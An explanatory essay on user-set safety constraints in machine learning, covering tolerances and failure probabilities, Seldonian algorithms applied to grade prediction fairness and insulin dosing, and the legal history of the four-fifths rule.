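# Setting user-controlled limits on harmful machine learning behaviour: who chooses the threshold, and how

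## What a limit on machine behaviour consists of, and who can set it

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples. An algorithm takes in data, such as past scans and the diagnoses that followed, and returns a trained system, usually called a model, that handles new cases. People now use models to help decide who gets a loan, what treatment a patient receives and how a car steers, and some of these models do harm. For a long time, people could restrain a model only indirectly, by adding a penalty for bad behaviour to the score that training maximises and adjusting the penalty's weight until the results looked acceptable. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built algorithms that take the limit directly, as numbers that someone has to supply: the maximum amount of a named harm, and the required degree of assurance that the model will not exceed it.

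A limit of this kind is a *safety constraint*, a requirement that a measured kind of undesirable behaviour stay at or below a stated level. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gave such constraints a general form and called the algorithms that satisfy them Seldonian. One example is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, which labels tumours benign or malignant. The harm occurs when the classifier labels a malignant tumour benign and the patient goes home. Suppose the classifier may miss at most 0.1% of cancers, and training may have at most a 5% chance of producing a classifier that misses more.

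That constraint has a measure of undesirable behaviour, which is the share of cancers the classifier misses. It has a *tolerance*, the largest amount of that behaviour the constraint allows, here 0.1%. And it has a *failure probability*, the largest allowed probability that the training procedure returns a system that breaks the constraint, here 5%. In symbols, with ε for the tolerance and δ for the failure probability:

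Pr(miss rate of the trained classifier ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Some papers write the tolerance as τ or α. *Threshold* is the loose everyday word for either number.

### Why there are two numbers

The tolerance is the highest miss rate allowed across patients, and the failure probability, δ, is the highest allowed chance that training produces a classifier that exceeds it. A trained classifier has a fixed true miss rate, perhaps 0.04% or 0.3%, which either meets the tolerance or does not, though nobody knows the exact figure. Chance enters through the training data, because a hospital that had collected different scans would have ended up with a different classifier. Thomas and colleagues explain the failure probability by imagining many complete training sets and a classifier trained on each. If δ is 5%, at most about five in every hundred of those classifiers should break the limit.

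A hospital trains its classifier once, and if the result is bad, the failure probability does not limit how bad it can be. Suppose 95 training runs in 100 yield a classifier that misses 0.1% of cancers, and the other five yield one that misses every cancer. The constraint is satisfied, but the average miss rate across all the runs is about 5%, fifty times the tolerance.

Some methods limit that average instead. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Policy Control* and point out that neither kind of guarantee strictly dominates the other. In the tumour example, a cap of 0.1% on the average miss rate rules out the disaster just described, but it permits a procedure in which half the runs yield a perfect classifier and half yield one with a 0.2% miss rate, which is over the limit. So a person who chooses 0.1% still has to say whether it applies to the average or to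 nearly every system that training might produce.

### A 5% chance of what?

Prinster and colleagues illustrate the older approach with an instruction that "the probability of causing harm should be at most 5%", which could mean at least four things. If the limit applies to each decision, the classifier may get one tumour in twenty wrong. A patient who goes through ten such decisions would then face about a 40% chance of at least one error, if the errors are independent, so a limit of 5% per person is far stricter. If the limit applies to each hour, the unit common for aircraft and automated driving, a machine that handles sixty scans an hour could make roughly one error in every 1,200 scans. If it applies to each trained system, 5% is the failure probability, and no patient's risk can be calculated from it without a tolerance.

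People who study how doctors talk to patients know this problem well. *Simple tools for understanding risks*, an article in a medical journal, notes that some listeners take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area, some for 30% of the time, and others on 30% of days like tomorrow. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient leaflets and similar aids, recommends stating the group and the time period, as in "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

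Breast screening shows how much can hang on the choice of group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In half the trial, radiologists read the scans under the standard double-reading procedure, without AI. They caught 73.8% of cancers, which means that they missed about 26%. But most women have no cancer to miss. Counted over everyone screened, the missed cancers that later came to light numbered 1.76 per 1,000 women, or a little under 0.2%. A rule that "at most 0.1% may be missed" would therefore ask radiologists to do somewhat better than they do now, or about 260 times better, depending on whether the 0.1% is a share of women or a share of cancers. (The comparison with the tumour classifier is loose, since that classifier judges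 tumours somebody has already found.)

A chatbot company faces the same choice between counting people and counting events. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while such signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages. These figures measure signs in what people wrote, not harm done by the chatbot. Still, a limit on bad replies in such conversations would be several times larger or smaller depending on whether it counted people or messages.

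The risk to each person can also be much smaller than the risk that somebody gets hurt. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) discusses a factory owner's choice, in effect, between poisoning a pond and poisoning a river with a million people living downstream, each of whom runs a one-in-a-million risk. If those risks are independent, the chance that at least one person comes to harm is nearly two in three. Similarly, if the tumour classifier misses exactly 0.1% of cancers, it keeps to its limit but has a 63% chance of missing at least one cancer in a thousand.

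### Why the limit is seldom zero

It makes sense to tolerate some missed cancers because the only way to guarantee none is to call every tumour malignant, which would send every patient with a harmless lump for cancer treatment. Any classifier that labels some tumours benign will sometimes miss a cancer, unless the two kinds of tumour never look alike.

No finite test could prove a classifier perfect, even if it were. A classifier that catches all of a thousand cancers could still have a true miss rate of one in a thousand. Drug regulators face the same limitation, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reminds drug-safety staff that a side effect nobody saw in the trials may still exist. The 2019 framework therefore requires high probability rather than certainty. An algorithm that had to be certain would be "paralyzed with indecision", according to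 the framework's explanatory website, UMass' *AI Safety*.

Moral philosophers have met the same obstacle when considering the risks people impose on each other. Smith observes that making toast imposes some risk, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a right against every action that raises one's risk of death, however slightly, would make human society impossible, since nobody could drive through a town where others live.

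A limit of zero is achievable where somebody can remove the hazard itself. Engineers do this when they replace a flammable material with one that does not burn, a practice that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls inherent safety. The tumour classifier's hazard cannot be removed, because it comes from telling some patients that they are fine, which is what makes the classifier useful.

### What a stricter limit costs

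Part of the price is data. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for tests in which nothing goes wrong: after n cases without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. To show with that confidence that a classifier misses at most 0.1% of cancers, a hospital therefore needs about 3,000 cancers that played no part in training, and the classifier must catch them all. The same calculation gives the cost of other limits:

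| Tolerance | Failure probability | Cancers needed, with none missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 5% | about 30,000 |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter takes ten times the data, whereas making the failure probability five times stricter takes only about 50% more. Cancers are also scarce. The figures Gommers and colleagues give imply about seven or eight per 1,000 women screened, so finding 3,000 would mean screening about 400,000 women, nearly four times as many as in their trial.

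When the data cannot show that any candidate meets the constraint, algorithms of the type that Thomas and colleagues describe return *No Solution Found*. This can happen even when a candidate does meet it. For example, a classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through a test on 3,000 cancers without a miss. Otherwise, the hospital keeps its *baseline*, the existing practice or system against which people compare a new one. If the baseline is a pair of radiologists who miss a quarter of cancers, rejecting the classifier also leads to deaths. Thomas and colleagues concede that their approach may not be workable when there is no baseline and somebody must decide immediately. They also note that an algorithm that always returns No Solution Found satisfies every safety constraint.

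The other common drawback is the *false alarm*, a harmless output or action that a safeguard blocks. For the classifier, it is a benign tumour flagged as malignant. Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody picks the score above which a case counts as suspicious. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but also flags more healthy people. When the harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber the real cases found. In the Swedish trial, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, but about fifteen women in every thousand were wrongly flagged, while radiologists found cancer in five. OpenAI likewise says that its search for users in distress has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

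A better system can reduce this trade-off. In the half of the trial where software helped the radiologists, they caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other half, with no increase in false alarms. But for any given system and dataset, tightening the limit makes some other result worse.

### The people who might choose

The *designer* builds the learning algorithm and decides which limits can be set, and the *user* applies the algorithm and sets them. Thomas and colleagues say the user can be almost anybody, from a child with a robot kit to a scientist with a dataset. UMass stresses that users tend to know their own field well and machine learning poorly, so under the framework the designer handles the statistics and the user supplies only a definition of bad behaviour and a probability. For the tumour classifier, the designer might be a university researcher and the user a hospital.

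The *affected people* are those who bear the harm if the limit is too loose, or lose the benefit if it is too strict. Their interests can conflict. A patient with cancer wants a limit that allows very few missed cancers, while a patient with a benign lump has good reason to fear the false alarms that come with it. Neither knows beforehand whether their lump is cancerous. A *regulator*, a public body with power over what hospitals may use or companies may sell, can also set the limit and overrule the user.

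One person may have several of these roles. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, divides the people involved in a risk into those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide, and treats some combinations of these roles as ethically problematic. A hospital that saves money with the classifier and also sets its tolerance both benefits and decides, while its patients are exposed to the risk. Giving every exposed person a veto would not solve the problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because people would block one another and nothing would happen.

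Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, lists who should evaluate a risk, and by which rules, among the basic ethical problems of the subject. For a safety constraint, this means asking who chose the number and on what grounds. Thomas and colleagues chose the 0.1% in the tumour example to explain a formula, and gave no clinical reason for it. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues based the limit on the rate of missed cancers under standard reading. The new method would pass if the data ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than that. It passed, with a rate about 12% lower and a margin of error that extended to 18% higher. If the limit had been 0.1% of cancers, both the software-assisted readers and the ordinary ones would have exceeded it by a factor of about two hundred or more.

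## Predicting university grades: a limit typed in by the user

Suppose a university wants to predict applicants' grades from their entrance exams, so that its staff can read only the promising applications. If the predictions are too low for women and too high for men, some women who would have done well will lose places. Thomas and colleagues used this problem to show that a person who knows little about machine learning could type in how much bias to allow and leave the rest to the algorithm. They also applied the framework to insulin doses, and researchers have since extended it to language models, but predicting grades is the simplest case in which the user supplies the numbers.

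In the older penalty method, the designer writes a function f(θ) that scores a model θ, and the algorithm searches for the model with the highest score. The user has to find a penalty weight that suits the dataset. The user could instead exclude biased models before the search, but whether a model is biased depends on the whole population of applicants, and the user has seen only a sample.

The alternative, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, first set out, gives the designer a different problem to solve:

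maximise f(a), subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a is a learning algorithm, D is the training data and a(D) is the model the algorithm returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour minus the tolerance, so a model breaks the limit when g is above zero. The function f scores whole algorithms, and the condition after "subject to" also applies to whole algorithms. The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who works with probabilities.

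The designer therefore has to meet the condition in advance, without knowing the user's data or what the user will consider harmful. Thomas and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of good behaviour from the user to the designer. UMass says that after a failure, people should look for the design that would have let the user prevent it, rather than for the user's mistake. But only the statistical work moves to the designer, because the user still chooses the limit, and the framework offers no protection against a harm that the user never thought of.

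### From the typed limit to a model

The algorithm for predicting grades takes the student records, a measure of bias, a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. It first splits the records at random, using 20% to choose a model and 80% to test it.

The algorithm uses the smaller part to select a *candidate*, the model with the lowest prediction error among those likely to pass the test. It can estimate a model's chances of passing because the test's formula and the number of test records are already fixed. The estimate is cautious because a candidate that looks barely good enough on the small part will often fail on the large one.

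The *safety test* then measures the candidate's bias on the larger part and adds a margin for sampling error. If the total is at most ε, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise, it returns No Solution Found. Because bias can run in either direction, the algorithm runs the check once for each direction and allots half of δ to each.

The records are split because a search through many models will turn up some that look fair on the records searched only by luck, and a test on those same records wouldn't reveal this. For the same reason, the algorithm tests only one candidate. If it tested twenty and returned any that passed, a 5% chance of error on each could add up to a 100% chance of returning a bad one. The guarantee depends only on the safety test, so a poor method of choosing candidates makes the algorithm refuse more often but doesn't raise the chance of returning a bad model above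 δ.

Thomas and colleagues built two versions of the test. One calculates its margin using Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that holds for any data whose values lie within a known range. The other uses Student's t-test, which relies on the observed spread of the data and assumes that sample averages roughly follow a bell curve. The t-test needs far less data, but its guarantee is only approximate, so they call that version *quasi-Seldonian*. They defend its use by noting that high-risk medical research relies on the same test.

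### The bias in the grades

The data came from 43,303 students in Brazil. For each student, Thomas and colleagues had nine entrance exam scores, the student's sex, and the grade point average for the first three semesters on a scale from 0 to 4. They trained three standard types of model to predict the average from the exam scores: a linear regression (which fits a weighted sum), a small neural network, and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). None of the models used the student's sex to make a prediction.

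All three overrated men and underrated women. The measure of bias was the difference in average error between the sexes, in grade points. The table also includes linear models trained with a penalty on bias, and models from the t-test version of the new algorithm with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
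| Linear, penalty weight 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Linear, penalty weight 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Limit of 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Limit of 0.05 and penalty weight 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Limit of 0.05 and penalty weight 1.0 | 0.01 |

A gap of nearly 0.3 is large on this scale, because most of the students' grades cluster towards the top.

An invented example in the same paper shows how such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. Job applicants belong to two groups whose true aptitudes average +1 and −1, and a résumé score equals an applicant's aptitude plus random noise. Because of the noise, the most accurate prediction multiplies the score by two thirds, which pulls it towards the overall average. The stronger group's average prediction is then about +0.67 instead of +1, and the weaker group's is about −0.67 instead of −1. The gap in errors is 0.67, and more data would not shrink it, because the biased model is the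 most accurate one available. A user who wants less bias must accept some loss of accuracy, and the grade models that kept to the limit had slightly larger errors overall.

The experiment is weaker evidence about δ than its size suggests. Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's grades by training on all the other students. This took 43,303 training runs, and the algorithm returned a model every time. But any two of those training sets differ by a single student, so the runs are nearly repeats of one draw of the data and cannot show how often a new set of students would lead to a model over the limit. The data also cover only people who enrolled, because nobody else has university grades. An admissions office would use the model on all applicants, and the guarantee does not extend to them unless their results would follow the same pattern.

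### A tolerance in place of a penalty weight

The penalty method trains a model to minimise its squared error plus λ times the gap, where λ is the penalty weight. Thomas and colleagues argue that users can choose ε more easily than λ because ε has a unit they understand. In the grade problem, ε is a number of grade points. λ is the number of squared grade points of error that count as much as one grade point of bias, and few admissions officers have an intuition for that number.

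Their results support this claim. In the résumé example, bringing the average gap down to 0.1 requires a weight of about 4.9. They found that figure by training models at many weights on a thousand simulated datasets, which no real employer has. With the grades, a weight of 1.0 brought the gap to 0.04, while a weight of 0.1 barely changed it. A user who had learned the right weight on one problem would have got the other wrong. The penalty method also returns a model no matter how few records it has, and on small datasets those models often broke the limit even at high weights.

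Part of the advantage, though, comes from the safety test, which other methods could also use. A university could train models at several penalty weights (λ), pick one, and check it once against a tolerance (ε) on records it had kept aside. Thomas and colleagues accept that an algorithm that tuned λ automatically and backed the result with a statistical bound would count as one of theirs under their definition. The user would still have to supply ε for the check, but nobody would have to guess λ.

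Even with a familiar unit, users still have to decide which number to choose. The university could judge whether 0.05 of a grade point is a lot by estimating how many applications it would affect. If staff read only applications with a predicted average of 3.0 or more, a gap of 0.05 works roughly like a handicap of 0.05 for women at the cut-off. Staff could count how many women in past years had predictions less than 0.05 below the cut-off. If there were twelve a year, the tolerance would put about twelve women's applications at risk of going unread, and people could debate whether that is acceptable. This is only an estimate, because the limit applies to average errors, and errors near the cut-off may be larger or smaller. The grade experiments tested only algorithms, so they provide no evidence for the claim that users find ε easier.

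Unlike a tolerance, a penalty weight expresses how much accuracy the user would give up for a little less bias. Someone who types 0.05 learns only afterwards how much accuracy was lost, and cannot say that 0.06 would be fine if it made the predictions much better. Thomas and colleagues recommend their framework when one requirement outranks the others, and methods that balance several goals when none does. So a university that types in a tolerance has already decided that keeping bias within that limit comes before accuracy.

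Given plenty of data, the basic algorithm settles on a model whose bias is just under ε, because slightly more bias makes the model slightly more accurate. Thomas and colleagues regard this as a defect, since the aim was to avoid discrimination as far as possible, not to produce exactly the permitted amount. They therefore made a variant that keeps the safety test and adds a penalty for bias to the score. With a penalty weight of 1.0, the variant cut the gap in the grades from 0.03 to 0.01. A weight of 0.1 had no visible effect, but the limit still held. Without the safety test, the same weight had left a gap of 0.26. The variant suits a user who can set a maximum acceptable bias but would prefer less, and who has only a vague idea of how much accuracy to give up for it.

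### Five definitions of fairness

The user also chooses what to measure. To show that their approach could work with different ideas of bias, Thomas and colleagues used it to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness from the research literature. A *false negative* here is a student the model wrongly predicted would fall below 3.0, and a *false positive* is one it wrongly predicted would reach 3.0.

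| Definition | What the limit compares between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Shares predicted to do well, as a ratio | at least 0.80 |
| Demographic parity | Shares predicted to do well, as a difference | at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | False negative rates | at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | False positive rates | at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both error rates together | at most 0.35 |

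The first two rows use the same pair of numbers but can give different results. If a model predicts success for 10% of men and 5% of women, the difference is 0.05, well inside the limit, but the ratio is 0.5 and fails. If the shares are 90% and 73%, the ratio passes and the difference fails.

They ran 250 trials for each combination of definition and training set size. Each trial trained a model on a random sample of students, then used a separate, larger sample to check whether the model kept to the limit. Unlike the 43,303 near-identical runs, these trials properly test δ. They compared their algorithms with ordinary classifiers and with several settings of two fairness methods designed by other researchers, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

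The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. The ordinary classifiers usually broke it, whatever the amount of data. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints each failed under at least one definition, and on small training sets they often failed even at the kind of fairness they were built for. Some of their other failures are less telling, because Fairness Constraints is designed only to limit disparate impact, and where Fairlearn had no setting for a definition, Thomas and colleagues set it to equalise error rates instead. The rival methods also returned a model every time, while the Seldonian ones could return no model. They often did so on small samples, and some of the models they did return were less accurate. With enough data, the accuracy was comparable.

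The limits are generous. A tolerance of 0.2 on false negatives would permit a model that overlooks 10% of the men who go on to do well and 30% of the women who do. UMass uses 0.1 for the same measure when it shows readers how to type in a limit. Neither source gives a reason for its number, and Thomas and colleagues say they picked theirs for illustration and that the application would normally determine the limits.

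Some limits cannot be met together. In the résumé example, an employer might want both groups to get the same average prediction and also want the average errors to match. The groups' true averages are 2 points apart, so equal average predictions would make the average errors differ by 2 points. An algorithm given both limits should nearly always return No Solution Found. This result can show the employer that the two ideas of fairness conflict in these data, but the employer has to decide which one to give up.

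### How much data a strict limit takes

For a measure that runs from 0 to 1, such as an error rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives the safety test this margin:

margin = √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of test records and ln is the natural logarithm. The candidate passes if its measured value plus the margin is no higher than the tolerance. Turned round, the formula gives the number of records needed for a given margin, m = ln(1/δ) / (2 × margin²).

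| Margin | Failure probability | Test records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | about 600 |
| 0.05 | 1% | about 921 |
| 0.05 | one in a million | about 2,800 |
| 0.01 | 5% | about 15,000 |
| 0.01 | 1% | about 23,000 |

As with the tumour classifier, a stricter δ requires fairly little extra data. Even a failure probability of one in a million increases the number of records needed only slightly more than halving the margin does. A stricter tolerance requires far more extra data here than it did for the tumour classifier, since making the margin five times smaller multiplies the number of records by 25. The increase was smaller in the tumour calculation because it assumed a test without a single miss. When some errors do occur, chance variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

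The margin can be as large as the tolerance only if the candidate shows no bias in the test. If it shows a bias of 0.03 and the tolerance is 0.05, the margin can be at most 0.02, which takes about 3,700 records. Tightening the tolerance to 0.04 looks like a small change to the user, but it reduces the margin to 0.01 and raises the number of records needed to 15,000.

The grades are harder still, because errors in grade points can range more widely than from 0 to 1. The test pairs each woman with a man and takes the difference between their prediction errors. If predictions and grades both stay between 0 and 4, that difference can be anywhere from −8 to 8, a range of 16, and the number of records needed grows with the square of the range. 80% of the students would supply at most about 17,000 pairs. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin would then be about 0.17, more than three times the tolerance,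 and a perfectly unbiased model would fail the test. The t-test version, which Thomas and colleagues used for the grades, avoids this problem because it depends on how much the errors actually vary, which is far less than their possible range.

In the résumé example, both versions used a tolerance of 0.1. The Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more often than not, while the t-test version needed around 10,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a model over the limit in any of the trials, so a user who asked for 95% assurance in effect got much more than that, but needed more data to get it. The t-test version also failed less often than δ allowed. Its weaker theoretical basis did no harm in this example, though a user with more unusual data could not count on that.

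Pairing also makes the same typed limit hardest to verify for the smallest groups, who may need it most, because the number of pairs cannot exceed the size of the smaller group. If a university wanted the same protection for a minority of 5% of its students, it would have about 1,700 pairs instead of 17,000, and a margin about three times as wide.

Thomas and colleagues reject dropping the limit and going back to ordinary regression when there are too few records. They do mention a weaker guarantee, under which the algorithm could return a model unless someone could use the same data to show with confidence that it broke the limit. That would protect the user from a charge of negligence, but it would also reverse the burden of proof, since a small dataset would make it easier for a model to pass.

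### After the algorithm returns a model

The failure probability covers every run of the algorithm, including those that return no model. If a thousand universities each run the same algorithm on their own records with δ = 0.05, 900 might get No Solution Found, 60 a model that keeps to the limit, and 40 a model that breaks it. The algorithm has met its requirement, because it returned a harmful model in 4% of runs and δ allows 5%. But 40 of the 100 universities that received a model have a harmful one.

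The chance that a returned model breaks the limit can be as high as δ divided by the share of datasets for which the algorithm returns a model. If it nearly always returns one, as it did with the grades, this upper bound is close to δ. With δ set to 5%, the bound rises to 50% if the algorithm returns a model for only 10% of datasets. If it returns one for 5% or fewer, every returned model could break the limit and the guarantee would still hold.

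That could happen if users set a limit that no model can satisfy. Every candidate would then break the limit, but the safety test would still let one through up to 5% of the time. Almost every user would get No Solution Found, and the few who got a model would all get one that breaks the limit. Similarly, when doctors screen for a rare disease, most positive results can be false even if the test seldom errs.

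A user therefore needs to know both δ and how often the algorithm returns a model on data like theirs. Thomas and colleagues report this rate alongside the failure rate in the five-definition experiment, and the algorithm returns a model more often as the training set grows. If two universities both type 0.05 for δ, one that gets a model from a few hundred records, where the algorithm usually returns no model, has less reason for confidence in it than one that gets a model from 40,000.

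Setting several limits at once raises the risk again, because each limit in this framework has its own δ. Five limits at 5% each could leave up to a 25% chance that the returned model breaks at least one of them. A user who wants to keep the overall risk to 5% can combine the limits into one or set each δ at 1%. By the arithmetic above, lowering δ is one of the less demanding changes to ask for.

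### Where 0.05 and four-fifths came from

The 5% failure probability is a statistical convention. Ronald Fisher popularised it in the 1920s as a convenient threshold for taking a result seriously, and researchers in many fields have used it since. It has no connection with university admissions or with what happens to a woman whose application nobody reads. The tolerance of 0.05 grade points has even less precedent. Thomas and colleagues chose both numbers themselves, acting as the user, without input from a university or applicants.

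Only one limit in these experiments, the 0.80 for disparate impact, came from an outside source. Thomas and colleagues trace it to a committee on testing that advised California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. Under the rule, an employer that hires half of its male applicants should hire at least 40% of its female applicants, which is four-fifths of the rate for men. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the ratio in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the guidelines, officials generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small.

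The legal doctrine behind the ratio, disparate impact, is separate from it. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971 that a hiring practice could be illegal because it disproportionately excluded minority candidates, whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff first shows a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff may respond by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. A low ratio helps the plaintiff only with the first step.

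Computer scientists needed a definition they could calculate, so *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) formally defined disparate impact using a general version of the 80% rule. It acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula" and that employers could justify a disparity. Later papers and software often kept the ratio without these qualifications. Thomas and colleagues warn that their definitions may differ from the legal ones, but they also write that the Supreme Court applied the rule, which makes the rule sound firmer than it was. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to this borrowing from law, which its subtitle calls "epistemic trespassing".

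*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) found that vendors of hiring software were building the four-fifths ratio into their products as a constraint, although employers could legally defend a test with a lower ratio by showing that the test was valid. The study suggests that vendors were catering to employers' fear of lawsuits. It also observes that once software can easily reduce a disparity, an employer who doesn't use it gives the plaintiff an argument for the last step of the case. The tool's availability could therefore make the ratio close to compulsory.

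The ratio also becomes stricter than in the guidelines when a user types it into a Seldonian algorithm. Officials compare the hiring rates they observe, whereas the algorithm has to show with 95% confidence that the true ratio is at least 0.80. Suppose a test covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women and selects half the men. Selecting 400 women would satisfy the guidelines, but passing the safety test would take about 433, by the usual approximation. The California committee chose a tolerance but no failure probability, so a user who adds one changes the rule.

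The federal government has been withdrawing support for the guidelines since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines embraced an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to the Justice Department's summary, they had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. However, DirectEmployers (2026) reported that White House reviewers extended the guidelines' record-keeping requirements to mid-2029 on 24 June.

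The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) sets out the agency's timetable, which projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The four-fifths ratio was never binding law. The EEOC notes that under Title VII it can make binding rules only about procedure, records and reporting.

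The statute has not changed. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a note to employers from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, points out that the June opinion is neither a court ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue, according to the National Law Review, and a growing number of states and cities require bias audits of automated hiring tools. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by the EEOC's former chair, makes the same point about AI and argues that the law's test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

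An American employer who types 0.80 into hiring software can therefore still give a legal reason for it, though a weaker one than in 2019. A court may find the ratio informative, but meeting or missing it does not decide the case. A university predicting grades in Brazil never had that legal reason, so it would have to justify its number by what happens to the applicants on either side of the line.

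## Insulin dosing: a limit set relative to current treatment

A doctor who lets software adjust a patient's insulin can require that dangerous episodes become no more common than they are under the patient's current treatment. The doctor then doesn't have to specify an amount of harm, whereas a university that limits bias in a grade predictor has to specify an amount of bias. Thomas and colleagues tested this kind of limit on simulated people with diabetes in the same 2019 paper as the grade experiments.

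In type 1 diabetes, the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar (glucose) from the blood into muscle and liver. People with the condition take insulin by injection or through a pump. A steady *basal* supply covers the hours between meals, and a *bolus* dose before eating covers the meal. A bolus calculator, often a phone app or part of the pump, works out the mealtime dose. The one in the experiment used this formula:

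dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR

CF is the fall in blood glucose that one unit of insulin should produce, and CR is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit should cover. Both vary from person to person, and a doctor has to estimate them. Suppose someone has a blood glucose of 158 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a target of 108, and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate. With a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10, the dose is 10 units: 4 to correct the blood glucose and 6 to cover the meal. With a CF of 10 and a CR of 8.5, it is about 12 units. For the main simulated patient, the first pair of settings was close to the best available, while the second caused frequent low blood sugar.

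Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which damages the body over years, while too much can lower it enough to cause confusion, coma or death within hours. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which severe lows tripled the death rate over the following five years. Repeated moderate lows also make people worse at noticing the next one, so they may not realise they are unfit to drive. Nobody can rule out lows completely, and a doctor who tried to by giving very little insulin would leave the patient's blood sugar permanently high.

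### The simulated patient

The experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts in place of animal trials for testing insulin treatments. A virtual adult ate three meals a day, of random sizes and at random times. The physician's starting policy drew a pair of settings at random each day from a range with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. Some variation is necessary because an algorithm with data from only one pair of settings cannot estimate how any other pair would perform. After a number of days, the algorithm could replace the physician's range with one of 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter of the size. Otherwise it returned No Solution Found, and the physician's range stayed in use.

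The algorithm tried to keep blood sugar near 108 mg/dL. Its score penalised each minute's reading by the square of its distance from 108, and readings below 108 counted twice as heavily as readings equally far above. The safety constraint used only the penalty for readings below 108. By that measure, a minute at 54 mg/dL did about twice as much harm as a minute at 70, and a minute at 100, which is perfectly healthy, did a very small amount. The constraint was

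average harm under the new range − average harm under the physician's range ≤ 0

with a failure probability δ of 5%. Thomas and colleagues say that they chose a small δ because safety is critical, but they do not explain why 5% is small enough.

To judge a smaller range, the algorithm looked back at the days when the settings fell inside it, roughly 19 out of 75. It compared the harm on those days with the harm over all the days, allowing for chance in both estimates. Unlike the Seldonian algorithm for grades, which tested a single candidate on data kept aside, this one tested all 27 candidates on the same data. It therefore had to divide the 5% among 28 estimates (27 candidates and the baseline), which left less than 0.2% for each. A rough computer model of the patient helped cancel out some of the day-to-day noise, although the settings that looked best in the model would have caused frequent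 low blood sugar in the patient.

The rival method used the same data, the same 27 options and the same score, which already penalised low blood sugar. It picked the range with the best predicted score, without a safety test.

### Results with one month to one year of data

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data, from five days to a year. Their algorithm never chose settings that made low blood sugar more common. By the rule of thumb from the tumour example, no failures in 200 trials puts the true failure rate below 1.5%, well under the permitted 5%. Without the rough patient model, the algorithm sometimes failed, but still in far fewer than 5% of trials. The algorithm first returned new settings with about a month of data, often returned them from about 75 days, and always did by about five months.

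The standard method returned new settings every time, and these often made low blood sugar more common. Thomas and colleagues plot its failure rate without stating the peak in the text, but they report that the method was safe in at least 95% of trials once it had roughly 75 days of data. Their own algorithm began to act at about the same point, so they conclude that its guarantee required little extra data. Waiting 75 days before using the standard method might have been nearly as safe, but a doctor would have had to know that 75 days was long enough for this patient. Thomas and colleagues learned that only by simulating the same patient hundreds of times.

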